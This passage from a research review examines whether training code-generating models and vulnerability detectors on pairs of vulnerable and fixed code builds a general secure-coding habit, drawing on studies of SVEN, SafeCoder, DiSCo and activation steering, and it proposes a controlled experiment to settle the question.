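Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are model A's scores on repairs published before and after its cutoff. $B_{\text{old}}$ and $B_{\text{new}}$ are the scores of model B, whose cutoff is later than both groups of repairs, on the same two groups. Suppose A scores 40% and 28%, and B scores 46% and 41%. The exposure effect is then $12 - 5 = 7$ points. This could be an underestimate, since older repairs have had more time to spread and B may also have memorized them better than the newer ones.

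Verbatim recall probably does not explain SVEN's gains. He and Vechev tested SVEN on short, hand-written programs from a different source than the training pairs, partly to avoid code in the models' pretraining data. A model cannot complete those programs by reproducing a patch from BigVul, although it could still apply a template.

### Changing the code but not its meaning

Renaming a variable or adding a comment does not make a function more or less vulnerable. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six detectors with 11 changes of this kind, including renaming and reordering a function's parameters, inserting code that never runs, and pasting code from the training set into a comment.

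Changing the test functions lowered accuracy on Devign by an average of 2.5 percentage points. On VulDeePecker, a set of C and C++ samples that mostly concern buffer and resource errors, the F1 score fell by 4.3 points. When the researchers made the same change to the training functions, the detectors recovered about two-thirds of the loss. A different change to the training functions increased the loss to 3.2 points on Devign and 5.9 points on VulDeePecker.

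The small average loss is evidence that the detectors were not recalling exact text. Renaming identifiers, which should defeat a detector that had memorised whole functions, lowered scores by about one point or less. But the detectors had learned to ignore only the edits they had trained on, not irrelevant edits in general. Adding comments or renamed variables to preference data would probably have the same limit, teaching a model to ignore only those edits.

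Risse and Böhme also tested whether training on fix pairs helps with ordinary code. They added the fixed versions to Devign's vulnerable functions, which come from the media library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Averaged over the six detectors, accuracy was:

| Training data | Ordinary test functions | Vulnerable and fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary functions | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Fix pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

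Detectors trained on pairs were better at classifying new pairs from the same two projects, but little of the improvement extended beyond those pairs. About 54% of the functions in Devign are labelled safe, so a detector that labelled every function safe would have done nearly as well on the ordinary test as one trained on pairs.

For models that write code, the evidence is more favourable. He and Vechev changed the author's name, the indentation, the comments and parts of the code in the prompt for a task that removes an email address from a database. CodeGen's security rate varied with these edits, but it was 100% on every version with SVEN's vectors for secure code and never above 1.6% with the vectors for vulnerable code.

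This is too consistent for recall of particular prompts, but a template could produce it, because the repair for SQL injection is nearly always to pass the user's text separately from the query. Another of their examples is also consistent with a template. After a call to `malloc`, which returns a null pointer when memory runs out, SVEN's model often added the missing null check. In one program it went on to check the result of `fgets`, which can also be null:

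```c
if (fgets(buf, 1024, stdin) == NULL) {
    perror("fgets");
    exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
}
```

A template that carries over from one function to another is useful, unless the model starts to apply it everywhere, as happened with ProSec.

### Weaknesses absent from training

Testing a model on weaknesses that its training data lacks is the most direct way to look for a general habit. The two main studies of mined pairs both did this, using CodeQL to score the programs that compiled or parsed. The table gives the share of those programs that were secure:

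| Model | Unseen weaknesses | Without security training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, SVEN | 4 types | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| CodeGen-2.7B, SVEN | 13 further types | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| StarCoder-1B, SafeCoder | Types outside its training set | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | Same | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2, SafeCoder | Same | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B, SafeCoder | Same | 57.7% | 67.4% |

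SVEN raised CodeGen's rate of secure code by 33 points on the weaknesses it was trained on, by 24 points on the first four unseen types, and by eight on the other 13. One of the four was CWE-119, whose relatives were in the training data, so part of the 24-point gain may come from training on similar weaknesses. But SVEN also helped with unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), where a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker can supply, and with hard-coded passwords and keys (CWE-798). These gains are evidence of transfer because neither type has a close relative among the nine SVEN was trained on.

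The transfer was uneven. In one task on file permissions, the security rate fell by 19.9 points. Across the 13 further vulnerability types, security improved clearly for five, including weak encryption and plain-text storage of secrets, and changed little for the rest. He and Vechev think the training data lacked the relevant behaviour for the types that did not improve.

SafeCoder's results are worse, and He, Vero and colleagues conclude that it does not generalise strongly to new CWEs. They also used a stricter comparison, with models that had received the same ordinary instruction training as the SafeCoder models but no security training, whereas SVEN was compared with an untouched model. SafeCoder's training set also covers some of the types that SVEN had not seen, such as file permissions, so its unseen types are a different and possibly harder selection.

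Another way to measure transfer is to remove the tested weaknesses from a training set and see how much of the improvement remains:

$$T = \frac{\text{improvement with the tested weaknesses removed}}{\text{improvement with them included}}$$

A value of 1 means the model did not need examples of those weaknesses, and 0 means it learned nothing useful from examples of other weaknesses.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports such a test with synthetic pairs. StarCoder2 received LPO training on a version of DiSCo without any of the CWEs in two benchmarks:

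| Training | Insecure: SecurityEval | Insecure: LLMSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| LPO, tested weaknesses removed | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| LPO, all of DiSCo | 11.4% | 12.6% |

On SecurityEval, $T = (56.3-16.6)/(56.3-11.4) = 0.88$, and on LLMSecEval it is 0.89. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement did not depend on training on the tested weaknesses.

A stricter test would probably give a lower value. DiSCo covers 431 CWE types, many of which overlap. Removing the pairs for operating-system command injection (CWE-78), for instance, would leave any pairs for the broader category of command injection (CWE-77) unless a benchmark also listed CWE-77. CodeQL and Bandit had also checked the secure answers for every kind of problem, so an answer written to illustrate one weakness may show how to avoid several others. The same two tools then scored the results, and the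 comparison did not measure whether the programs worked.

The nearest equivalent for mined pairs gives much lower values of $T$. He, Vero and colleagues removed the 465 pairs they had collected and trained only on SVEN's, which cover nine of SafeCoder's 25 CWE types. StarCoder-1B's security rate was 62.9% without security training, 74.1% with SVEN's pairs and 92.1% with both sets, so $T$ is 0.38. For Phi-2, the rates were 69.9%, 69.2% and 90.9%, so $T$ is about −0.03. Even 0.38 is probably too high as a measure of transfer, because 18 of the 60 test tasks came from SVEN's tests of weaknesses covered by its training pairs. A 37-point rise on those 18 tasks alone would account for StarCoder's whole improvement with SVEN's pairs.

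The difference between 0.88 and these values may come more from DiSCo's wider coverage than from its being synthetic. Training on hundreds of kinds of weakness is more likely to teach a model what they have in common. Mined corpora could offer similar variety, but only if builders keep the rare types and find prompts for them.

Transfer to other languages looks even harder, because Quan and colleagues measured lower combined scores in C and C++ after training on DiSCo's Python pairs.

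### New projects and other corpora

Vulnerability detectors have been tested on unfamiliar code more than code-writing models have. Li, Bui and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same detector, UniXcoder, on each of several corpora. They tested each copy on held-out functions from its own corpus and on BenchVul, their separate benchmark of vulnerable functions and fixed versions. Half of BenchVul's functions are vulnerable, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

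| Training corpus | Accuracy on its own test functions | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |

TitanVul is their own corpus of 38,863 pairs, from which AI agents removed changes that did not fix a vulnerability. A detector trained on it scored 18 points higher on BenchVul than on TitanVul itself, so BenchVul is not simply a harder test, and the BigVul detector must have relied on something that works only in BigVul. On BenchVul, the BigVul detector flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and, by the published scores, about 87% of the fixed ones.

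Li, Bui and colleagues suggest that such drops reflect memorisation. A drop alone cannot show this, because a detector that relied on a quirk of the corpus, such as the spaces at the ends of lines in BigVul, would show the same drop without having memorised any functions.

SafeCoder's result is the most encouraging for mined pairs. A detector trained on its fewer than 1,300 pairs did about as well on BenchVul as on familiar data, and nearly 20 points better than one trained on BigVul. A detector trained on all the public corpora, merged and deduplicated, reached only 64.7% accuracy on BenchVul. Clean mined pairs therefore contain a security signal that carries over to other projects, and adding many poor pairs can obscure it. SafeCoder's variety of languages and weaknesses may explain part of its lead, since the gap was smaller on BenchVul's C and C++ functions, at 67.6% against 55.2%.

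In *Data and Context Matter* (2025), Safdar, Mateen and colleagues report that their detector's performance fell only 4% to 6% when they tested it on PrimeVul, compared with 40% to 70% for earlier detectors. They credit their corpus, VulGate, which includes many pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. Such pairs should make it harder for a detector to rely on a project's general style. But VulGate also merges ten older corpora, including PrimeVul. Unless the researchers removed PrimeVul's test functions and their copies from the training data, the small loss is not evidence about unseen code. VulGate+, a separate set of 500 functions checked by experts, is a better basis for their claim.

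### Directions inside the model

If a model had a general concept of secure code, its internal activations might show it. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) looked for such a concept in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by the model, covering five CWE types and labeled with CodeQL.

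They first trained probes to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones using the model's activations. The best probes were right 71% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of weakness. For four types, the signal was clearest in layers 9 to 11 of 32, but for missing certificate checks it was clearest in the last layer.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses when writing code. Yan and Yao switched off attention heads, which pass information between tokens, one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one. The heads with the most accurate probes were no more likely than others to affect the preference. This is a reason for caution about the probes that Lbath and Amini trained on PrimeVul, which also show only that the information is present.

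The researchers then steered the model without retraining it. For each important head, they subtracted its average activation on vulnerable programs from its average on safe ones, and added the difference $v$ while the model wrote new code:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\sigma}$$

Here $z$ is the head's output, $\sigma$ is its usual variation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They found that pushing towards safety alone often damaged the program's function, so they added a second direction, from safe programs that failed to safe programs that worked. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 of the model's own safe and working programs:

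| Weakness | Vulnerable: original model | Vulnerable: fine-tuned | Vulnerable: steered | Working: original → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 25.7% | 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 70.6% | 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 47.1% | 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

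These are the best results from several settings tried on the test tasks, and there were only 51 to 70 tasks for each weakness. CodeQL checked security, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs worked. Even so, the effects on cross-site scripting and deserialization are too large to dismiss. The model could distinguish safe from vulnerable code for these weaknesses before it was trained to. If the same is true of other models, preference training may mostly strengthen a distinction they already make, which could explain how SVEN achieved so much with 803 pairs.

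Yan and Yao built each direction from pairs for one weakness and used it on tasks for the same weakness, so the experiment does not establish one general direction for secure code. A stronger test would apply the direction for unsafe deserialization to tasks that invite cross-site scripting. The results varied, and fine-tuning helped with three weaknesses but made two worse. Both findings fit separate categories better than a single habit of secure coding.

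### Why showing a patch is not the same as training on it

Qilong Wu and colleagues tested whether models pick up secure coding from an example in the prompt. They took 200 functions from BigVul, covering 75 CWE types, and showed six models either the vulnerable or the fixed version before asking them to write new code. Models that had seen fixed code reproduced flaws about as often as those that had seen vulnerable code. The difference was between 1.0% and 5.5%, too small to rule out chance, and rewording the prompt had no real effect.

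Errors in BigVul's labels weaken this result. Zhang and Chen overturned 43% of the labels, and where a label is wrong, the two groups saw equally safe code, which would shrink any real difference between them.

Even with perfect labels, the result would not predict the effect of training. An example in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and doesn't specify which feature to copy. Preference training adjusts the weights over many pairs, each with the better answer labeled. Working with CodeGen, He and Vechev found that adding the comment "The following code is secure" to the prompt gave no control over security, whereas the vectors they trained on fix pairs had a large effect. Similarly, Yan and Yao found that written security hints moved the activations of the important heads almost at right angles to the safety direction.

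Qilong Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that large gains will need something like fine-tuning. But another of their experiments shows that fine-tuning on text unrelated to code can also change the security of the code a model writes. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on ordinary online comments. The rate of security problems in the models' programs rose by a relative 16%, or 34% if the comments were toxic, while the programs worked as well as before. A change in security after training on fix pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the fixes, unless it is compared with a control run that had similar training but didn't teach the fixes.

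### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would keep the model and the loss the same in every run and change only which pairs the model sees:

1. Choose an open model with public pretraining data, so that researchers can search the data for each repair. Use a masked preference loss such as LPO, because ordinary DPO might fail on nearly identical answers whether or not the lesson generalises.
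2. Keep only mined pairs in which an attack succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one. Zhang and Chen's audit could supply C and C++ pairs, and the exploits that Afonso and colleagues collected could supply JavaScript ones.
3. Group the pairs into families of related weaknesses, such as memory bounds, injection and access control. Train once on all the families, then again with each family removed in turn. Replace the removed pairs with an equal number from the other families, so that every run has the same amount of data.
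4. Keep some projects, along with their forks, out of every training set. Base the test tasks on flaws from those projects that became public after the model's cutoff.
5. Train a control on the same pairs with a random half of them reversed, so that it has no consistent reason to prefer the fixed versions.
6. Score new programs with functional tests and attacks, and count only those that pass both.

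For each family, the share of the lesson that carries over from the other families is

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{removed}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{included}} - S_{\text{control}}},$$

where each $S$ is the share of programs that are both working and secure. Suppose the control scores 30% on injection tasks, the model trained on every family 42%, and the model trained without injection 33%. Then $T = 3/12 = 0.25$, so most of what the model learned about injection came from injection pairs. If the model trained on every family barely beats the control, the ratio means little, because there is no lesson to transfer.

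Detecting gains of this size requires many tasks. With 300 tasks per family, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about five points. Comparing the runs task by task would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between them, and repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

The test tasks should also include the variations from the start of this section:

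| Result, compared with the control | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Better only on functions from the training pairs | Recalled patches |
| Better in new projects, but only around familiar function calls, with checks added where they are wrong | Local templates |
| Better on new forms of the trained weaknesses, with $T$ near zero | Separate weakness categories |
| $T$ well above zero for most families, including in a language absent from training | A general habit |
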